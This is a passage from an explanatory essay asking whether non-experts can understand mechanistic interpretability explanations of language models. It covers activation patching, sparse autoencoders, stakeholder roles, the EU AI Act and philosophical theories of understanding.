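# Do People Understand Mechanistic Explanations of AI?

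## What is a mechanistic explanation of an AI model, and why might people not understand it?

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model describes how the model's internal parts produce its behaviour, including what each part does and how the parts work together. The research field that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability, and today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, but nobody decides or knows in advance what any of those numbers will do. Researchers can therefore inspect every number in a trained model and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

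The idea of mechanistic explanation is older than AI. Philosophers of science developed it for biology and neuroscience, where explaining why something happens often means showing how it happens. Marcin Rabiza applies it to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), where XAI stands for explainable AI. In this approach, researchers break the network into candidate parts, match each operation to the part that performs it, and sometimes rebuild the mechanism to check the explanation.

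In one of Rabiza's cases, a team at OpenAI worked out in 2021 how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. They sorted the neurons (the network's smallest computing units) in its first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Filters that respond to stripes feed detectors for rudimentary lines, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. The team then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this plan, and the resulting curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

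Most people can probably follow that story, because lines and curves are things they can picture. Language models are harder.

### How a language model produces its next word

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in plain terms. The paper introduces a tool, also called PatchLens, that shows the inside of a model in a web browser, and compares it with another teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts, about half of whom used PatchLens.

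The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The largest model in the Llama 3.1 family has 126 layers.

Each layer has two components. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, always earlier ones and never later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the large one, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their results to what was there before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can therefore write the whole process, leaving aside some rescaling, as a running sum:

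state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, or internal state.

The last step, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", the token "Rome" has the highest probability. The model also predicts the next token at every earlier position, such as after "The" and after the "um" in "Colosseum", but a chat window doesn't show those predictions. To produce a second token, the model adds the first to the text and runs again.

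### Reading a state and replacing it

Since the unembedding turns a vector into words, researchers can also apply it to the state at a middle layer. This technique, called the logit lens, lists the tokens that the state comes closest to predicting. Lincroft and colleagues used it on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", reading the state at layer 20 at the position of "Tower". "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Neither word would naturally come straight after "The Eiffel Tower", so the list seems to reflect information the model has built up about the tower more than a prediction of the next word.

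The reading is only approximate. The unembedding is suited to vectors as they are after the last layer, and a state in the middle of the model may look quite different. Later layers may also overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 10, or never use it. Barez and colleagues therefore call the method correlational. It shows what someone can read out of a state, but not whether the model's answer depends on it.

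To settle that, researchers change the state and watch the output. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run of the model into another. The example from Lincroft and colleagues uses three runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the first, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the model answers "Paris". The tool saves the layer 20 state at "Tower", the last token of the landmark's name. In the second run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the model answers "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the tool replaces the layer 20 state at "um", the last token of "Colosseum", with the saved Eiffel Tower state. The rest of the computation runs as usual, and the model answers "Paris".

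The model's structure limits how this can have happened. Nothing to the left of "um" can have changed, because information never flows backwards through the text. Nothing at layer 20 or below can have changed either, apart from the one replaced state. The difference must therefore come from later layers using the state at the "um" position. As the model processes "is in the city of", attention in those layers carries something from the replaced state to the last position, directly or in stages, and the prediction there changes from Rome to Paris, even though the prompt still contains the word "Colosseum".

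So replacing the state at that one place was enough to shift the answer in this pair of prompts. The patch shows that the answer depends on what the state at "Tower" contains, whereas the logit lens could show only that "Paris" was readable there.

It is easy to conclude too much from this experiment. A single patch does not show that the model stores the landmark's location only at layer 20, or only at the last token of the name. Copying the state at layer 15 or 25 might have had the same effect. The experiment also does not show that the same layer and token matter for a different pair of landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues state both limits, and research studies address them by repeating the patch across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

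The patch also replaces the whole state, including everything it holds about Paris, France or iron towers, so the result doesn't show which part of that information produced the effect. The patch was "enough" only in a fairly weak sense, because the rest of the network was running normally and contributed to the result, including whatever makes the model treat "is in the city of" as a cue for a city. Barez and colleagues describe a stricter test of sufficiency, in which a set of components has to reproduce the behaviour while everything outside it runs on states from a different input. They also ask whether the components are necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers when researchers remove them. Three runs with one patch don't show whether they are.

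### Features and circuits

To find out which part of a model's state matters, researchers need a way to divide the state up. Many single neurons respond to several things that look unrelated to humans, so much of the field works with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity, possibly spanning many neurons, that responds to one kind of content. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing the pattern should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

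The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. It has to rebuild each state as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary, with only a few patterns active at a time. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original state, z lists how strongly each pattern is active, and D turns that list back into a state. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes most of its values to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Rabiza describes how a team at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used the method in 2023 to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language, Hebrew text or nutrition statements.

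A sparse autoencoder produces only numerical patterns. To give a pattern a name like "legal language", a person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate it most strongly and write down what they have in common. For a reader who never sees the numbers, that short description is more or less the explanation, and it can be a poor one even when the pattern is real.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C, because C followed B last time. In a small two-layer model, this takes two attention heads, one in each layer (each layer has several of these units running in parallel). The first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B.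 At the second B, the second-layer head uses that information to find C and raises the probability of predicting it.

Anyone can follow this by tracing the letters, but circuits in large models are messier. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Diagrams built from features can also have so many nodes and connections that researchers must prune and group them before people can understand the diagrams.

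### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a valid explanation in this field must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, which turns text into probabilities for the next token, and not the surrounding product, which includes search tools and rules for picking a token. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the model, so a rule of thumb that helps people predict the model without describing anything inside it is not ontic. A causal-mechanistic explanation runs from cause to effect step by step, with no unexplained gaps. The Eiffel Tower patch is at best one step in such an explanation, since it leaves out how the state at "Tower" came about and what the later layers did with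 it. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could prove wrong. The claim that the answer depends on the layer-20 state at "um" is falsifiable because the patched run might have kept answering "Rome".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge an explanation by its explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the internal states it implies at each layer match the model's actual states over some range of inputs. An explanation that matches only the model's final answers has behavioural faithfulness, which is weaker. For example, a table that pairs landmarks with cities would give the same answers as Llama on the two prompts above, but it would be a bad account of how Llama arrives at them.

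None of the four conditions concerns the person receiving the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with "epistemic" ones, which aim to make something understandable or predictable to somebody, idealising it if necessary. An explanation could meet all four conditions without making sense to anyone outside the laboratory that produced it.

They still hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do with it, and they want more research on what makes explanations accessible to different people. But in their view, these factors affect only which valid explanation is best for a given person, not whether an explanation is valid.

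### Why people might not understand

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes two things that people want from explainable AI, interpretability and comprehensibility. Users can study and understand how an interpretable system mathematically turns inputs into outputs. A comprehensible system supplies symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, that let users relate the input to the output, even if the system's workings stay hidden.

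Their example is a doctor explaining a diagnosis. The doctor can sketch for colleagues the technical route from symptoms and test results to the diagnosis, and the colleagues can check it. The patient hears about a few high-level indicators from the tests but doesn't learn how the tests work. The doctor resembles an interpretable system to the colleagues and a comprehensible one to the patient.

Either way, a lot depends on what the user knows. Interpreting a system requires some grasp of its technical details, which Doran and colleagues thought most users were unlikely to have for deep neural networks. Comprehending a system requires background knowledge, since users have to work out for themselves how the symbols relate to the answer. The logit lens requires both. Anyone can read the word "France" in the list for "Tower", but a person who does not know what a layer is will have trouble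 explaining why it is there.

Rabiza's chapter, which Springer brought out in 2026, draws on this distinction to state the problem. Mechanistic explanations make AI systems more interpretable, Rabiza argues, but they do not necessarily make them more comprehensible. Part of the trouble is a lack of suitable concepts. Deep learning picks up subtle statistical regularities, and these often correspond to no idea that people already have. (Researchers disagree about how far people could acquire the missing concepts.)

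People may also lack the technical proficiency to follow a mechanistic explanation, which requires some knowledge of AI methods. A detailed explanation presumably requires more than a high-level one. Rabiza points to the evaluation of LIME, a well-known method from 2016 that identifies which parts of an input most influenced a prediction. The participants were trained computer science graduates, but people without that training will continue to demand explanations.

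Rabiza suggests a possible remedy, which relies on mechanisms having levels. A developer looking for an error could get a detailed description, and an end user could get a simplified description of the same mechanism. Rabiza leaves to future work whether people would understand the simplified version. For that work, Rabiza proposes user studies of how individual stakeholders comprehend mechanistic explanations, along with a suitable theory of understanding. A stakeholder is anyone with a reason to understand an AI system, from its developers to the people its decisions affect.

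Studies of whether people understand explanations need a theory of understanding. An experimenter might ask people whether they feel they understand, have them predict the model's next answer, or have them retell the explanation in their own words. The results could easily disagree, and we couldn't tell from the data alone which test measured understanding. Páez made the general point in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), arguing that efforts to explain a model or a decision lack a well-defined goal without a prior grasp of what it means to understand one.

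### Faithful, understood, and understanding the model

People often treat three questions as one: whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether a person understands the explanation, and whether the person understands the model as a result.

A faithful explanation accurately represents the causal chain behind a model's decision, according to a definition that *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* takes from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. Researchers can test faithfulness with patching and similar experiments, without showing the explanation to anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation agrees with the user's own understanding of how the model decides, and the two can vary independently.

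A mechanistic explanation can be easy to understand but wrong. A reader could repeat the explanation "the model looks the landmark up in a list of cities", draw a diagram of it and pass a quiz on it, but would still misunderstand Llama if it contains no such list. Conversely, a circuit diagram can be accurate in every connection but too large for anyone to take in.

Barez and colleagues think that current research practice favors persuasive explanations more than it should, because researchers often show that a method's outputs are understandable and informative but pay less attention to whether they are faithful to the model. Their scheme for evaluating methods scores human interpretability separately from attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity, so that a good score on one cannot substitute for a good score on another.

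Someone may fully understand a faithful explanation and still not understand the model. A person who follows the patching example in every detail can say why "Rome" became "Paris", but they know about only one dependence, in one pair of prompts. They could not yet say what would happen with another landmark, at another layer, or if the prompt asked for the height of the tower. If they conclude that Llama stores its geographical knowledge in layer 20, they will have drawn a false conclusion about the model from a true explanation. The AI they use every day is also probably an assistant built around a model, with its own tools and instructions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that when the relation between model and system is complex, explanations of the model may not be enough to explain what the system does.

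## Who needs to understand the mechanism, and for what purpose?

Whether people need to understand an AI system's mechanism depends on what they are trying to do. A developer may want to fix an error, while a patient may only want to know whether to accept the treatment the system recommended. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) therefore sort the people around a system into six roles and consider what each would want to know.

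Creators build the system. Operators enter data and receive the outputs, and executors use the outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people affected by those decisions, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners audit or investigate the system. Developers are therefore creators, auditors and regulators are examiners, and a professional user such as a doctor is usually an operator, an executor or both. Someone who plans a route on a phone is an operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor of a medical system is the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who agrees to it.

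Tomsett and colleagues expect creators to want better performance, executors to want good decisions, and decision-subjects to want reasons, perhaps to challenge the outcome. Examiners may have to reconstruct what a system did months earlier, which is possible only if it stored its explanations or can reproduce them exactly. Information about how a system works internally should help creators and examiners, but Tomsett and colleagues think it probably matters little to executors who don't operate the system themselves.

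These expectations come from thinking through scenarios rather than asking people. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) studied practitioners in industry and also found distinct roles: people who build models, people who try to break them, and people who use their results. Practitioners' needs also varied with the stage of the project.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that classifying people by role conflates what they know with what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, yet they know very different things. An auditor may want the same fine detail as a developer without having a developer's training. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal, practical or personal, and may concern machine learning, the subject of the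 data, or the wider social setting. Needs include debugging a model, complying with regulations, acting on an output and contesting a decision, and several kinds of people can share any of them. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects, and people who work with a system every day may notice errors its developers miss.

### One medical prediction, several questions

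*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) discusses a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. Researchers developed it using data from patients at a military hospital in Beijing. It uses measurements from brain scans, the patient's age, the cause of the injury and the time since it happened. It was right for 88 per cent of patients in a separate validation set, which included patients from another hospital in Guangzhou. Eight patients regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold at which a family may withdraw life support. The model had correctly predicted seven of those recoveries.

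This model is a linear function of nine inputs, so anyone with the formula can see how much each input contributes. If people still have questions about it, more detail about its mechanism would not answer them.

| Person | Question | Can they find the answer in the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs drive the predictions? | Yes |
| Medical researcher | Do the model's correlations fit earlier findings about the brain? | Largely, if they know the literature |
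| Auditor or regulator | Does the model do worse for some groups of patients? | Not without data on those groups |
| Hospital manager | Will the model work for our patients? | No |
| Doctor | How much should the prediction count if a blood test points the other way? | No |
| Patient's family | Why does the model predict no recovery, and how far did that influence the doctors? | Only the first part |

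Nyrup and Robinson analyse the questions of the researcher, the manager and the doctor. The other rows apply the roles above to the same model.

The model relies partly on activity in the default mode network, a group of connected brain areas that can be affected by depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and meditation experience. If the new hospital's patients differ from those in Beijing in such ways, the correlations may not hold, and neuroscientists don't know enough to tell the manager whether they will. The doctor also needs facts about the body rather than the model. Suppose a blood test detects an enzyme that is also correlated with recovery. Agreement between the test and the model should make the doctor more confident if the enzyme comes from a separate process, but it adds little if the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that the model measures.

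Nyrup and Robinson conclude that how explainable a system is depends on the audience and the purpose. In their view, called explanatory pragmatism, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. This view assumes a particular theory of understanding, which is open to dispute. The Beijing model is highly explainable to researchers who want to build on it, but less so to managers and doctors.

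Tomsett and colleagues take the purposes of an explanation from the goals of people in each role, while Nyrup and Robinson take them from what matters in the conversation where someone claims that a system is explainable. Nyrup and Robinson's approach leaves room to argue about what the audience *should* be able to do. A hospital might think that families need reassurance, while a patients' lawyer might think that families should be able to challenge the prediction. The two could then disagree about whether the model is explainable even if they agreed on every fact about it.

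One worry is that almost anything could then count as a good explanation, and Nyrup and Robinson accept a version of it. If a coma patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then facts about the stars would explain the prediction well. Nyrup and Robinson reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that offering relatives only coherence would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. This seems right, but the requirement of truth then comes from the choice of purpose and not from the definition. Anyone who uses the framework to judge mechanistic explanations therefore has to say explicitly that the explanation must be faithful to the model.

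### What affected people ask

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI and let them ask their own questions. Participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retirees and carers. Half considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment service had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question a researcher in two 15-minute periods. For the second period, participants also received a list of questions that AI practitioners had supplied for an earlier study.

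Participants asked 69 questions about the system's context, such as why anyone wanted to introduce it and who was responsible for it. Another 89 were about its use, 43 about its data and 187 about its specifications, which included its inputs (such as age or education), errors and limits. Many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, came up only after participants had seen the list, so the figure of 187 may overstate the demand for technical information.

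Participants did ask some technical questions without prompting. Those who considered the employment algorithm asked which personal characteristics it used and how much each one counted, mostly before they saw the list. Participants also asked about errors and limitations in the first period. A description of the algorithm's internal parts would not answer one employment counsellor's question, which was whether the conversation with the job-seeker would still be possible, since some people open up only at the third or fourth meeting.

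The study shows that people with a stake in a system ask about much more than how it works, and that their questions depend partly on what they know they could ask. It can't show how much affected people would want to know about features or circuits in a language model, because neither system in the study was a language model. The employment algorithm used logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

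### Which of these questions can a mechanism answer?

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) follows the vision scientist David Marr in dividing questions about AI systems into four kinds. He uses the example of a bank's system for assessing loan applicants. The clerk who enters an application asks *what* the system does: which inputs it takes, in what format, and what it outputs. The employee who decides on the loan, the applicant and the examiner ask *why* it does that. They want to know what about the applicant's circumstances makes a score of 0.794 a sign of high risk, or whether a foreign birthplace raised the score. Engineers ask *how* the system gets from input to output. It might, for instance, have learned an internal category that roughly corresponds to "foolhardy". Sometimes engineers also ask *where* in the hardware this happens.

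According to Zednik, only how- and where-questions require looking inside the system. People can answer why-questions by looking at the patterns in the world that the system learned to track. If so, mechanistic explanations are mainly for developers.

The boundary between why-questions and how-questions may be less firm than this suggests, because answering the first can depend on answering the second. An examiner who suspects discrimination can change the birthplace on an application and see whether the score moves. But suppose the system never receives the birthplace and infers it from a combination of name, school and address. Changing one of these at a time might reveal nothing, and the examiner might have to find the inferred category inside the system to learn why the applicant scored badly.

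The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead divides transparency into three kinds in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the rules a system follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how code carries out those rules, including the parts of the program and how they relate. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

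Rabiza argues that mechanistic explanations mainly provide structural transparency. Creel had doubted that a map of a deep network's parts would help even with this, because the neurons are so small and numerous. Rabiza answers that researchers can now work with larger units, such as circuits and features. These sometimes reveal a rule as well. For example, the circuit that continues repeated sequences follows the rule "find the last time this token appeared and predict what came next". But that rule covers only one behaviour, and algorithmic transparency requires knowing the rules of the whole system.

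Run transparency, or knowledge of what happened on a particular run, is even harder to achieve because a description of the abstract network leaves out hardware faults, software errors and unexpected inputs. These omissions matter a great deal to some affected people. If a clerk types an applicant's date of birth in the wrong format, the applicant needs to know about the error on that run, but even a perfect circuit diagram would show the system working correctly.

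A mechanistic explanation is most useful to a developer who wants to know which part of the system to change, or to an auditor who suspects that the system relies on something it shouldn't. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the inputs were correct or how a human used the output.

### Is it enough if experts understand?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish explanations for theorists from explanations for non-specialists. They place mechanistic interpretability among the explanations for theorists, since it aims mainly to give researchers and developers a scientific understanding of models. One could reasonably go further than they do and say that everyone else should simply trust the researchers, much as most people rely on medicines whose chemistry they couldn't describe.

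Some philosophers doubt that even professionals need to understand the inner workings of the systems they use. Durán and Jongsma's *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) argues that doctors can be justified in relying on an opaque system when there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as validation studies and a record of successful use. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2019) argues that interpretability is poorly defined and that people can often achieve its aims, such as detecting discrimination, by other means. Nyrup and Robinson discuss other critics, who warn that a general demand for explainability would lead hospitals to choose simpler and less accurate models, and that more patients would die as a result.

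A case that Nyrup and Robinson describe gives this side some support. Clinicians using a sepsis-detection tool did not care what they could learn from it about the cause, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was for. Two specially trained nurses monitored the tool and interpreted its outputs for the doctors. This is only one case, though, and clinicians would presumably care more about the cause if the treatment depended on it.

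The opposing argument is that a model's overall reliability doesn't show whether it is right in a particular case. An accuracy of 88 per cent means that the Beijing model is wrong for about 12 patients in 100, but a family can't tell from this number whether their relative is one of the 12. Someone who oversees the model has the same problem, since they are supposed to catch the individual cases where it fails. A person who contests a decision has to identify a specific fault, such as a false input or an irrelevant factor.

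Trust is also harder to justify when the experts work for the other party. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. The lender therefore has a reason to explain less than the applicant needs. Several participants in the study by Schmude and colleagues wanted to rely on someone else's judgment, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues regard this as a normal way to divide intellectual work but warn that it can make people too dependent on whomever they ask.

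These arguments show that overseers and affected people need to understand something for themselves, but not that it has to be the mechanism. The family could learn much of what they need to know from the nine inputs, the record of errors in similar patients and an honest account of how much weight the doctors gave the prediction.

The mechanism becomes important when the reasons people are given may not be the real ones. An employer might say that its system rejected an applicant for lack of experience, when the system had inferred the applicant's age and penalised them for it. Somebody outside the company should be able to trace the computation. The applicant need not be able to do so, but should understand that person's conclusion well enough to use it. If this is right, much of the dispute is about institutions: who gets to inspect the model, whose interests they represent, and how other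 people can tell whether to believe them.

### One mechanism at several levels of detail

Rabiza hopes to serve these audiences by describing one mechanism at several levels of detail. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) proposes a similar explanation in layers, from which each person takes what they need. Its example is a system that labels a wildlife photograph "gorilla". The first layer highlights the parts of the image that influenced the label. The second identifies those parts as features of a gorilla, and the third uses examples to show that the system does not label people as gorillas. Only the first layer has to come from the model's internal states. Rabiza's proposal is stricter because every level describes the same mechanism.

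A mechanism can be described at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and that neither description is uniquely correct. Similarly, a user could learn that InceptionV1's curve detectors assemble curves from lines, while a developer could study the individual weights in the same circuit, and both accounts would be true. Anthropic's researchers could also choose how many features to divide a small language model into. A small set gave a coarse but clear picture, and a larger set showed finer distinctions.

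Rabiza's proposal works best where people want to know the same thing in different amounts of detail, but the accounts of Zednik and of Nyrup and Robinson suggest that people often want to know different things. Changing the level of description doesn't answer a different question. A doctor who has to weigh a prediction against a blood test, for example, gains nothing from a simpler or more detailed description of the model.

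The evidence about what end users prefer is also indirect. Rabiza cites LIME's developers, who argue that laypeople prefer explanations listing a few weighted features. Such a list is not a high-level description of a mechanism, so a preference for it is weak evidence about whether people would want or understand such a description.

The simplified version may also be false. Researchers can test for this to some extent. Williams and colleagues mention causal abstraction, a framework that formalises how high-level and low-level descriptions of a network relate. Roughly, the high-level account should correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene on the network. If the network really assembles curves from lines, then disabling the line detectors should damage its ability to detect curves. Researchers should not present a simplified account that fails such tests to the public as an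 explanation of the mechanism, however easy it is to follow.

Some critics think that mechanisms are the wrong level for explaining complex systems. Rabiza discusses Daniel Kostić's argument that a model's complexity makes a mechanistic explanation practically unattainable from the start. In a large network, what each part does may depend so heavily on many others that describing the parts one by one is misleading. One alternative is a topological explanation, which appeals to the overall pattern of connections. Rabiza concedes that the successes so far are small. The work on curve detectors covered five of a network's 22 layers, and the language model that Anthropic divided into features had only one layer. Researchers have since experimented on much larger models, though a patch like the Eiffel Tower one identifies only one step of a mechanism.

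Williams and colleagues reject the related charge that the field is reductionist. In their view, a mechanistic explanation can use large parts as well as small ones, and the small parts are no more real than the large ones. This is a good answer in principle, but it does not show that every important behaviour has a high-level mechanism compact enough for a person to use. If a behaviour has no such mechanism, a simplified description for end users would have to leave out things that matter.

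### What the EU AI Act requires people to understand

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets duties about understanding for several of these roles. These duties apply to high-risk systems, including many used to hire people or assess their creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limitations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The article mentions tools that can help them interpret the output, but it does not require tools that reveal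 the model's internal workings.

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives affected people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where EU or national law makes an exception, or where other EU law already provides the right (DATUREX, 2024).

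None of the three articles requires a mechanistic explanation. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer what part the system played and what counted against them, which in Zednik's terms is mostly a why-question. A mechanistic explanation could still help the employer, or someone checking the employer, confirm that the elements the employer names made the difference. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reports that scholars doubt the right's effectiveness, partly because algorithmic processes are hard to turn into explanations people can understand.

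Article 86 also covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under a different annex, so a family in the EU facing a prediction like the one in Beijing might have to rely on other laws.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The postponed duties include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 was still part of the law on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It is in a separate chapter with other remedies, so the delay to the high-risk duties does not by itself determine when people can use it.

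## What does it take to understand an explanation?

The EU AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limitations, but it doesn't define understanding. Philosophers have offered several definitions, and a person may understand something by one definition but not by another.

The circuit that continues repeated sequences is small enough to show the differences. After A B C A B, it favours C. This works because an attention head in the first layer records each token at the next position, and a head in the second layer uses those records to find the token that followed the earlier B. Suppose a researcher draws this for an auditor as two boxes joined by an arrow. What would the auditor have to do to understand the drawing?

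### Knowing an explanation and grasping it

Understanding an explanation probably takes more than remembering what the researcher said. Grimm, in *Understanding*, imagines a woman in a coffee shop whose knee knocks the table and spills her coffee. People who understand why the coffee spilled can say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, and whether it would have spilled without the knock. Someone who had only heard from a reliable friend that the knock caused the spill would know the cause, but might be unable to answer those questions. Grimm concludes that understanding takes the further mental work of grasping what determines whether the coffee spills.

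A person can know a lot about the New York subway, such as its history and routes, without knowing how its parts depend on one another. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez reports Jonathan Kvanvig's similar view that people can know many unrelated facts but understand only when they have pieced them together.

For Grimm and Kvanvig, then, the auditor has to see what depends on what in the circuit. If the text had been A D C A B, no position would hold a record of a preceding B, and the circuit would not favour C. If the first-layer head stopped working, the second-layer head would have nothing to find, even if it still worked. The A makes no difference, because the circuit matches only the B, so it would also favour C after A B C D B. An auditor who thought that it matched the whole pair "A B" could repeat the researcher's description word for word and still get this case wrong.

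Other philosophers think that understanding requires only sufficient knowledge. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa treats understanding as knowledge of explanations, which improves as it becomes more like a scientist's. Minimal understanding takes the relevant concepts but no special abilities. Stuart explains in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that having a concept means being able to use it correctly. On this view, the auditor would have to know, on good evidence, that the two heads produce the behaviour, and would have to use a term like "attention head" correctly. The auditor would understand more if they could also rule out rival explanations, such as that the model memorised "A B C" as a common phrase. They could check this by trying sequences of nonsense words.

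Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, objects that knowledge can fall short of understanding. A student might know from a reliable teacher that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion without seeing how. People can also know that water is H2O while treating "H2O" as a label for some molecule or other. Strevens therefore holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, which means grasping both that its statements are true and how they fit together. Khalifa could reply that the student only lacks more knowledge, of the steps in between, in which case the two views may not differ much in practice. On either view, an auditor who knows "attention head" only as the name of a box does not yet understand the circuit.

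In 2013 Strevens offered no theory of what grasping is, and suggested that the question may be the deepest in philosophy. That doesn't help anyone who has to decide whether a particular auditor has grasped a particular diagram. Stuart reports that Strevens later described grasping a property as great proficiency in tasks related to it. This account is more useful because one could test the auditor's grasp by setting such tasks.

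Henk de Regt also ties understanding to what people can do. In an example that Páez quotes, a student answers correctly that carbon dioxide causes global warming but has no model of the climate that connects the two. The student knows the cause but doesn't understand why it has this effect. For de Regt, people understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on a theory intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to people if its qualities help them use it, especially to build models of new cases.

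The theory behind the circuit is the general account of how attention moves information between positions. An auditor who found this theory intelligible could use it to work out, for instance, how a circuit could require both A and B to match. The position of C would need a record of the two tokens before it, and the final position would need a record of the A before it. If an engineer found this easy but a lawyer found the theory unusable, only the engineer would gain understanding from the same diagram. Standards of intelligibility also change over time. In the seventeenth century, physicists generally accepted only forces that act by contact, but Newton's success led later physicists to treat action at a distance as the model of an intelligible theory.

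Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding by people's mental representations rather than by what they do. According to Stuart, Wilkenfeld first held that people understand something when they have a mental representation of it that they can modify in small ways to draw useful conclusions. In a later version, they understand it when they have a compressed representation that they can unpack when they need to. The auditor could therefore understand the explanation without saying anything or touching a computer. They could picture the two heads, imagine deleting one and follow the consequences. Or they could remember only "find the last B and copy what came next" and work out from that what each head must contribute.

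Alison Hills describes understanding in terms closer to what an outsider can observe. According to *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024), Hills lists abilities characteristic of understanding why something is so, including following someone else's explanation, giving it in one's own words, and drawing conclusions about similar cases. An auditor who met this standard could follow the researcher's drawing, explain it to a colleague in their own words, and say what would happen after A B C D B.

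### Six kinds of ability

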